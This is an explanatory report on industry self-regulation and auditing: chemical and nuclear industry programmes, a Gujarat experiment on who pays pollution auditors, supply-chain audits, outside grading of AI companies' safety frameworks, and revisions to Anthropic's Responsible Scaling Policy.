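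Responsible Care looks much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. The study counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital (their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a much smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

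The two sets of results are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so a manager who learns a safer procedure from another member has good reason to use it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so the manager has less reason to reduce them.

### Outside certification after 2005

The association answered its critics by changing the programme. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification of security (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), from 2005 every member had to let an accredited auditing firm examine its headquarters and some of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007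 to complete the first audits and have to renew the certificate every three years.

Andrew King believes that his study with Lenox helped the programme fulfil its promise, and he cites a federal report in support in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* Later research offers little support for this view. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

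Neither study proves that certification had no effect, since serious accidents are rare and emissions vary widely from year to year. But there are good reasons why the effect might have been small. Auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing goals, but they don't check its emissions against a limit because the programme sets none. By 2002 the law required 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary programme to add. Companies also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that researchers in Gujarat later tested in an experiment.

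While the association was bringing in outside auditors, it abolished its public advisory panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by a critic of the industry.

### Why INPO had more force

Shared fate is the usual explanation for INPO's strength. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed that one more accident could close every plant in the country. Chemical companies also knew that the public judged them together, but this didn't make them cut pollution any faster. Perhaps their shared fate was weaker. King and Lenox argue that the companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect with publicity as well as with cleaner plants. Nuclear operators also shared legal liability, which advertising doesn't reduce. The accident results fit this explanation reasonably well, because a chemical company's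 rivals have more to fear from its explosions than from its routine emissions.

The number of members must matter to some extent. INPO's members were a few dozen utilities, which had regional monopolies and hardly competed with one another. The chemical association had about 180 members, and most chemical firms didn't belong. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the difficulties that follow: bad firms join to look responsible, members shirk, and non-members benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. All of this is harder in a group small enough to meet in one room. The sixteen AI companies that made a joint pledge in Seoul are fewer still, but they compete fiercely. A small group also doesn't guarantee that members will fix their problems. Everett belonged to one, and his plant was still shut down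 more than a year after he learned that INPO had put it in its lowest category.

Sanctions explain more of what happened at Peach Bottom. Private criticism from INPO and the NRC, whose chairman also met Everett privately, failed from 1984 to 1987. The company's leadership changed only after the NRC had closed the plant and losses were mounting. Rees himself called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox quote the phrase to support their view that codes need sanctions. Responsible Care had no comparable enforcer. A chemical company that ignored the pollution code risked losing its membership, but no company ever had.

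The remaining difference is inspection, though the certification studies suggest that inspection alone may not achieve much. Responsible Care gained outside auditors, and its members' record did not measurably improve. However, its auditors examined management systems, while INPO's teams watched people at work. Peach Bottom suggests that even this closer inspection has limits. A visiting team raised the plant's rating a few months before the shutdown, and engineers found the operators asleep only by being present on every shift.

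The most likely explanation is that INPO's inspections had force because a regulator with the power to close a plant could read the results. Comparing nuclear power with chemicals can't prove this, because the two industries differ in all these respects at once. Nobody has measured INPO's effect on accidents as others have measured Responsible Care's.

### The argument over INPO's secrecy

Neither the people who lived near Peach Bottom nor the company's customers had any way of knowing that the industry had given the plant its lowest rating fifteen months before the NRC closed it. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, had to rely on a newsletter, The Nuclear Monitor, for some of INPO's findings from October 1987. Another group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, spent years in court trying to make the NRC release INPO's reports on plant incidents. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals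 court ruled that the government could keep such material confidential if a company had supplied it voluntarily and would not normally publish it.

Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking INPO's work. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made emissions data public. If INPO's ratings were public, a researcher could find out whether plants rated 5 later had more accidents than plants rated 1, and whether plants improved after a bad rating.

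The industry replies that privacy makes the criticism honest. The executives Claims Journal interviewed credited INPO's success to harsh reviews behind closed doors and the personal involvement of chief executives, more than to fines or public embarrassment. If operators and inspectors expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, operators will admit less and inspectors will write more carefully. Pate probably would not have called a member company's corporate organisation "lethargic and defensive" in a published letter.

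The argument has some merit, but the Peach Bottom record doesn't support it very well. Confidentiality did not make Philadelphia Electric candid, since the company tried to keep its investigation records from INPO too. The NRC was also blunt without confidentiality. In its public assessment of June 1986, it criticized "sloppy work practices" and management's "defensive attitude", much as INPO was doing in private.

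INPO's defenders can fairly answer that the public has the NRC's reports and doesn't need INPO's as well. That answer depends on the NRC continuing to inspect plants thoroughly. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the agency plans to cut back its inspections, and that a senior official has justified this by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. A former NRC official told the same reporter that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The NRC and INPO also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), in which the country accounts for its nuclear safety to other governments. If the NRC inspects less, it will have to rely more on INPO's judgement, and the public will have fewer inspection reports to read in place of INPO's ratings.

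## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

When American chemical companies accepted outside certification, they hired their own auditors, as most audited companies do. Such an auditor depends on the company it is judging for next year's work. Most earlier research on how far this corrupts audits was theoretical. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, let the researchers change the audit rules for about half of 473 factories and keep the old rules for the rest.

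### How the old system worked

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year, because the regulator's inspections were not enforcing the legal limits. Each factory chose an audit firm and paid it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and boiler fumes, and sent their report to both the factory and the regulator.

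The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

These safeguards achieved little. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator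 did little more than formally review the reports, and industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the scheme because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

### The four changes

The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 factories at random for the new rules, and the other 240 served as a control group. The new rules made four changes:

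- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
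- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some of the control factories. The regulator never saw these results, and they didn't affect anyone's pay. The measurements let the researchers compare ordinary audit reports with the real pollution.

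### What the auditors reported

The clearest example is fine particles in boiler fumes, which the law limits to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

The colleges' readings did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if factories had spent only as much on filters as they had to, or if the state had set the limit at a level that most factories already met. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who makes up a figure has no need to find out that a factory is doing well, since a reading slightly under the limit attracts no attention.

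Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at control factories were within the legal limits, and auditors reported a further 29% as compliant when they were not. Factories may have caused some of this gap, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. But factories under the new rules also knew the date, and the rate of false compliance reports there was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

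The new rules didn't end false reporting. For the fine particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules. The false reports therefore can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms that the trial happened to exclude.

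### The auditor's choice in numbers

An example with invented numbers helps show why. An auditor's client is a factory whose pollution is over the limit. She can spend 30,000 rupees to measure the pollution and report that the factory fails, or she can invent a passing result at no cost. Another contract next year would bring her 15,000 rupees in profit. If anyone catches her inventing results, she loses her certificate, which costs her 200,000 rupees.

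Under the old system, the factory pays the auditor 25,000 rupees. There is a 90% chance it will rehire her if she passes it and a 10% chance if she fails it, and the regulator catches one false report in a hundred. Under the new system, the central pool pays her 45,000 rupees. She has a 50% chance of similar work next year whatever she reports, and repeat measurements catch one false report in five.

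| Rupees | Old system, honest fail | Old system, invented pass | New system, honest fail | New system, invented pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 25,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Cost of measuring | −30,000 | 0 | −30,000 | 0 |
| Expected profit from next year's work | 1,500 | 13,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Expected penalty | 0 | −2,000 | 0 | −40,000 |
| **Total** | **−3,500** | **36,500** | **22,500** | **12,500** |

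Under the old system, an auditor is 40,000 rupees better off if she lies, and she loses money on the job if she is honest. Under the new system, she is 10,000 rupees better off if she is honest.

The auditor receives the fee whether she is honest or lies, so its size doesn't change how much more she earns by lying. If the old system had paid her 45,000, lying would still have earned her 40,000 more. A higher fee matters because auditors can't stay in business if they measure at a loss, and because an auditor with profitable work has more to lose if she is caught lying.

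Random assignment alone would also have failed in this example. It removes the 12,000 rupees that she gains by favoring the factory, but she would still save 30,000 by not measuring and face only 2,000 in expected penalties. Repeat measurements alone would nearly be enough, but she would still be 2,000 rupees better off lying. With these numbers, she tells the truth only if both changes are made. Different numbers would give a different answer, but Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to reinforce each other. They argue that if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even to an auditor who faced repeat measurements.

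The real incentives were less clear than those in the example. During the first year, nobody told the auditors what would happen to them if their readings were wrong, so they could only guess that they might lose the work. Pay for accuracy then gave them a more definite reason to be careful. A factory could still offer a bribe, though, and in the example a bribe of more than 10,000 rupees would make lying worthwhile again.

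### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories, including those that had not filed an audit. Factories under the new rules polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less than the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

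The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty control factories. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because the same factories had a history of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Most of the improvement came from factories that had been far over the limit and probably still exceeded it afterwards. The likely explanation is that managers whose factories were slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases above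 ten times the limit. Pande and Ryan (2023), two of the trial's researchers, later described penalties under this kind of regulation as large but infrequent.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of what factories spent on cleaning up.

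### How far the result reaches

The four changes were introduced together, and the trial was too small to test each one separately. The best evidence on any single change concerns the bonus for accuracy. When it began at the turn of the year, reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reported pollution in the control group stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time. The trial also does not show that payment from a central pool would work without repeat measurements.

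Even an honest auditor can't report on a factory that refuses an audit. In each year of the trial, roughly a quarter to a third of the factories in each group didn't submit an audit. Some said they weren't covered, but the researchers suspect that especially polluting factories in the control group were avoiding audits. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

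Auditing in Gujarat had three advantages that many fields lack. Pollutants can be measured, so a second team could test the same pipe or chimney and compare the results. The law set a limit for each pollutant, so it was clear what counted as a failure. The regulator could also punish factories, and in the year before the study began it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of those in the study.

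An audit of an AI developer would rarely have all three. A second team could repeat Larkfield's trial of Heron exactly, but it would have no fixed limit to compare the result with. The case for changing who pays may still hold, since a vague standard gives an auditor who wants to be rehired even more room to be generous.

The charity 3ie, which supported the trial, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response to make audits independent.

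### Why doubling inspections achieved little

In the same period, the researchers tested whether more visits from the regulator, like more honest auditing, would lead factories to clean up. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspection for a random group of factories. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the regulator's staff made the extra visits in teams of one environmental engineer and one scientist. The researchers spread these visits at random across the group, so the regulator couldn't choose where they went.

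Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. On its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the factories less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers built a mathematical model from the results and used it to simulate inspections. They estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That ratio depends on whether the model describes the regulator's behaviour correctly, whereas the experiment measured the small effect of the extra visits directly.

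Assigning auditors at random helped in the audit trial because it stopped factories from picking lenient ones. In the inspection trial, choosing factories at random sent inspectors to places that had little to hide and stopped them from acting on their suspicions. A sensible scheme might therefore prevent companies from choosing their inspectors but let inspectors decide where to look.

However, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information.

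### Which factory auditors report more violations

Private auditors also check working conditions in the factories that supply big brands. The brands write codes of conduct for their suppliers and rely on the audits to find breaches, sometimes with terrible results. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified only weeks earlier as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Some of them were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

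Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted an average of 6.5 violations per audit, in areas such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety. Because every factory in the study had at least two audits, they could compare each factory's results under different auditors.

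When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the auditors reported about 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid. This difference is consistent with the Gujarat trial, but modest. It may be modest because the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid still had limited power over the auditor. If so, the right to choose the auditor may matter more than the payment. But the two studies measure different things and can't settle the question.

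Other differences had nothing to do with money:

- If someone on the team had audited the factory before, the team reported about 4% fewer violations.
- More experienced teams reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.
- Training in auditing skills also helped. Seven more courses for the team's best-trained member went with about one extra violation per audit. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.
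- All-male teams reported the fewest violations. Mixed teams reported about 7% more, and all-female teams nearly as many as mixed ones.

These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The company did not assign auditors at random, although it said that it chose teams mainly by language and availability. Above all, no second team went back to check. A longer list of violations probably means a more thorough audit, since auditors have little reason to invent breaches, but it could also mean that one team records trivial faults that another ignores. Recorded violations also fell with each successive audit, with nearly three fewer by the fourth than at the first, but without a second check it is unclear whether factories became safer or learned what to hide.

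The result for returning auditors creates a practical problem. Short and colleagues recommend that brands rotate the individual auditors who visit a factory, because auditors who know a site can become lenient or stop noticing new faults. But managers at auditing firms told them that an auditor who already knows the site can finish faster and more cheaply. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for periods longer than a year, since it takes time to learn a client's books.

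## Grading AI developers from what they publish

Anyone can grade an AI developer from its published documents without a contract, fee or permission. The company therefore can't threaten to hire someone else next year, as Gujarat's factories could with their auditors. But the grader sees only what the company has released and what journalists or former staff have revealed, and can't send a second team to repeat the measurements.

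### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators cover a company's models, such as how they score on safety benchmarks. Others cover the company itself, such as whether it protects whistleblowers or lets outsiders test a model before release. The staff use public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered the survey in 2026. The other four companies did not, including xAI, which had taken part before.

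Seven outside experts then read the evidence. Each gives letter grades in the domains they know and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who agreed or from a mix of Bs and Ds.

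The table compares the new grades with those in the winter edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks only, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C− |
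| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | D− |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Letter grades exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI dropped a grade after losing 0.03 points. Scores at xAI and DeepSeek fell much further, although the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the winter.

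An average grade can also hide what reviewers think. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− after it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks.

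The overall grade partly measures agreement with the institute's aims. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The separate grade in the last column is more useful for judging a company's safety framework.

### What graders find in the frameworks

The institute concludes in its summary that companies' frameworks "sometimes lack" quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The reviewers' detailed comments suggest that these gaps are more common than "sometimes" implies. They found that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that almost no company gets an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. Outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind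 could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, a finding Axios featured prominently in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score is between 0% and 100%, and a promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers publish a quotation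 and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

In the paper's March 2026 version, Anthropic scores 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each score 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria for the frameworks domain of its own ratings, but its panel assigns the grades.

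Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. A fairer benchmark is the score a company would get by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues put this at 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the company would score 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis, which includes setting measurable limits, it would score only 28%. Companies could therefore appoint risk officers and auditors now, but they lack numerical thresholds partly because nobody has solved the scientific problem of how to set them.

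The scores also show that counting commitments can be a poor way to measure accountability. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but SaferAI gives seven of them zero for internal audit. Only G42 (90%), Anthropic (75%) and OpenAI (50%) score above 25% for external audit. Anthropic's promised review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. None of the twelve frameworks promises to let outside assessors report their findings without interference.

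SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The panel considers research and testing as well as written promises, and one point is a tiny difference on a scale that depends on judgement. G42's third place should be treated with more caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.

Published documents are particularly useful for detecting when a company loosens its own rules. Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework kept "substantially" but dropped the example. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but the August version says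 only that the company "may" show outside testers unredacted documents. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic published a long explanation of its 2026 rewrite. A company may loosen its text without changing what its staff do, but outsiders then have weaker commitments to hold it to.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Graders can also check whether companies have kept their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the companies on what they themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and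 agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Some of the companies also do little model development, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

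High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those whose models generate no images or audio received full marks. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no measure of what the companies would have done without them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Companies chose whether to sign, as chemical firms chose whether to join Responsible Care.

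### Whether grades change what companies do

Meta may have improved in response to its grades, but there are other possible explanations. It failed the first Index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. It later published a fuller framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. However, Meta had also reorganised its leadership, and it was one of five companies that published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute lists each company's progress but does not credit any of it to earlier grades.

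Google DeepMind's first framework is a similar case. In 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave the company 75% for its published safety policies, taking marks off because it had no policy on scaling up its models. The company had published a framework by May 2024, but it had already said before the grading that it was preparing one, so losing marks probably wasn't the reason.

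Rival developers may have influenced safety frameworks more than graders have. Anthropic claims that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. The timing fits, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the claim. SaferAI did influence G42's framework, but by helping to write it rather than by grading it.

Several companies weakened their safety commitments or disclosed less while they were being graded. In 2025 xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework, and in 2026 it stopped answering the institute's survey. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause had all received grades in earlier editions. Bad grades may still have prevented larger retreats, but there is no comparison group to test this.

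Grades may have more effect through other people than on the companies directly. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that scored technology companies on users' rights. Based on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, the study found that the index gave social movements information they could use. Legislators and prospective employees could use AI grades in the same way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames the poor results on a lack of regulation (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*), and he doesn't seem to expect companies to reform because of a bad grade. A public complaint may also have more effect when it can appeal to a law, as a watchdog's complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did in 2026.

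### Objections to the grades

A developer can fairly object that graders assess what it publishes rather than how safe it is. A company with excellent security and a short framework may score below one that promises a lot and does little of it. Some secrecy is also sensible, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

Stelling and colleagues accept that they can't tell these two companies apart, but reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, and that any liability from detailed promises is the accountability frameworks exist to provide. Wang and colleagues add that for each of their security indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. The reply is convincing for governance, because naming the person who can stop a release reveals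 nothing sensitive, but it is weaker for security, where the most informative details are also the most dangerous to publish.

Developers also disagree with graders about what a good framework should contain. Cohere leaves out the danger of models acting autonomously because it considers the research immature. The Frontier Model Forum defends rules that take competitors into account, since a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful rivals. The institute's reviewers answer that such rules encourage a race to the bottom, because when every company measures itself against the others, one that lowers its standards lowers them for all. Both arguments are sound, and a single company can't solve the problem by rewriting its own framework.

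### What published documents leave out

Graders of AI companies have no public data comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Omitted tests are the hardest to detect. Suppose Larkfield had run Heron's trial with novices twice, and the group with the model came out 20 points ahead the first time and 4 points ahead the second. A system card that reported only the second trial could be accurate in every sentence. A grader would probably give Larkfield credit for running the trial, because none of the nine companies in the 2026 Index ran one on the flagship model that the institute examined. A missing document is easier to notice. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results, outsiders could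 see the breach.

A company may report a test without explaining why the result supports its conclusion. In the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, one reviewer complained that the reasoning linking a test to a risk "is usually absent". For example, a reader may learn that a model failed most of a set of laboratory questions, but not why the company thinks this makes the model safe to release.

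Outsiders can learn almost nothing about how a company uses a model internally before release. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI told the institute how the timing of outside testing related to internal use. It said outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute recommended that it assess the risks before such use begins. The other eight didn't answer the question and so avoided that criticism, though their practices may be the same or worse.

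## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its outside reviews

METR has read unredacted versions of some of Anthropic's safety reports and published its opinion of them, whereas the graders work from published documents. The reports stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, changing both what it promises and what outsiders can check.

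### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's original policy rested on one public commitment, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This wording comes from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to contain the commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 text defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic calls these sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to stop if a model became dangerous before the matching protections were ready.

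| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Makes the original promise |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold; allows six months between full tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes; splits the threshold for automating AI research in two |
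| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise; adds Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause when it chooses |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
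| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction |

In its early revisions, Anthropic changed rules it had found hard to keep. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, the tests couldn't establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 of the policy then lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

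Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes. The three-month deadline had led staff to rush testing, and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But Anthropic didn't need any outsider to agree that the problem was the rules rather than its own failure to follow them. The public knows about these lapses only because Anthropic reported them.

Version 2.2 is harder to judge. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by an employee. That may be right, but Anthropic will find it hard to convince outsiders that the timing of the change was a coincidence.

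### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0 Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps this division and presents both sets of measures in a table. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that neither attackers working for a leading state nor a malicious employee can use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and regular tests of how Claude behaves. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

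The policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals that Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to develop an in-house method that found as many ways past the filters on biological and chemical weapons as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026.

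Anthropic set that goal, ran the comparison and declared that it had met it. Even so, a goal with a date and a measurable result is easier to check than a promise of adequate safeguards. The policy also says that Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027.

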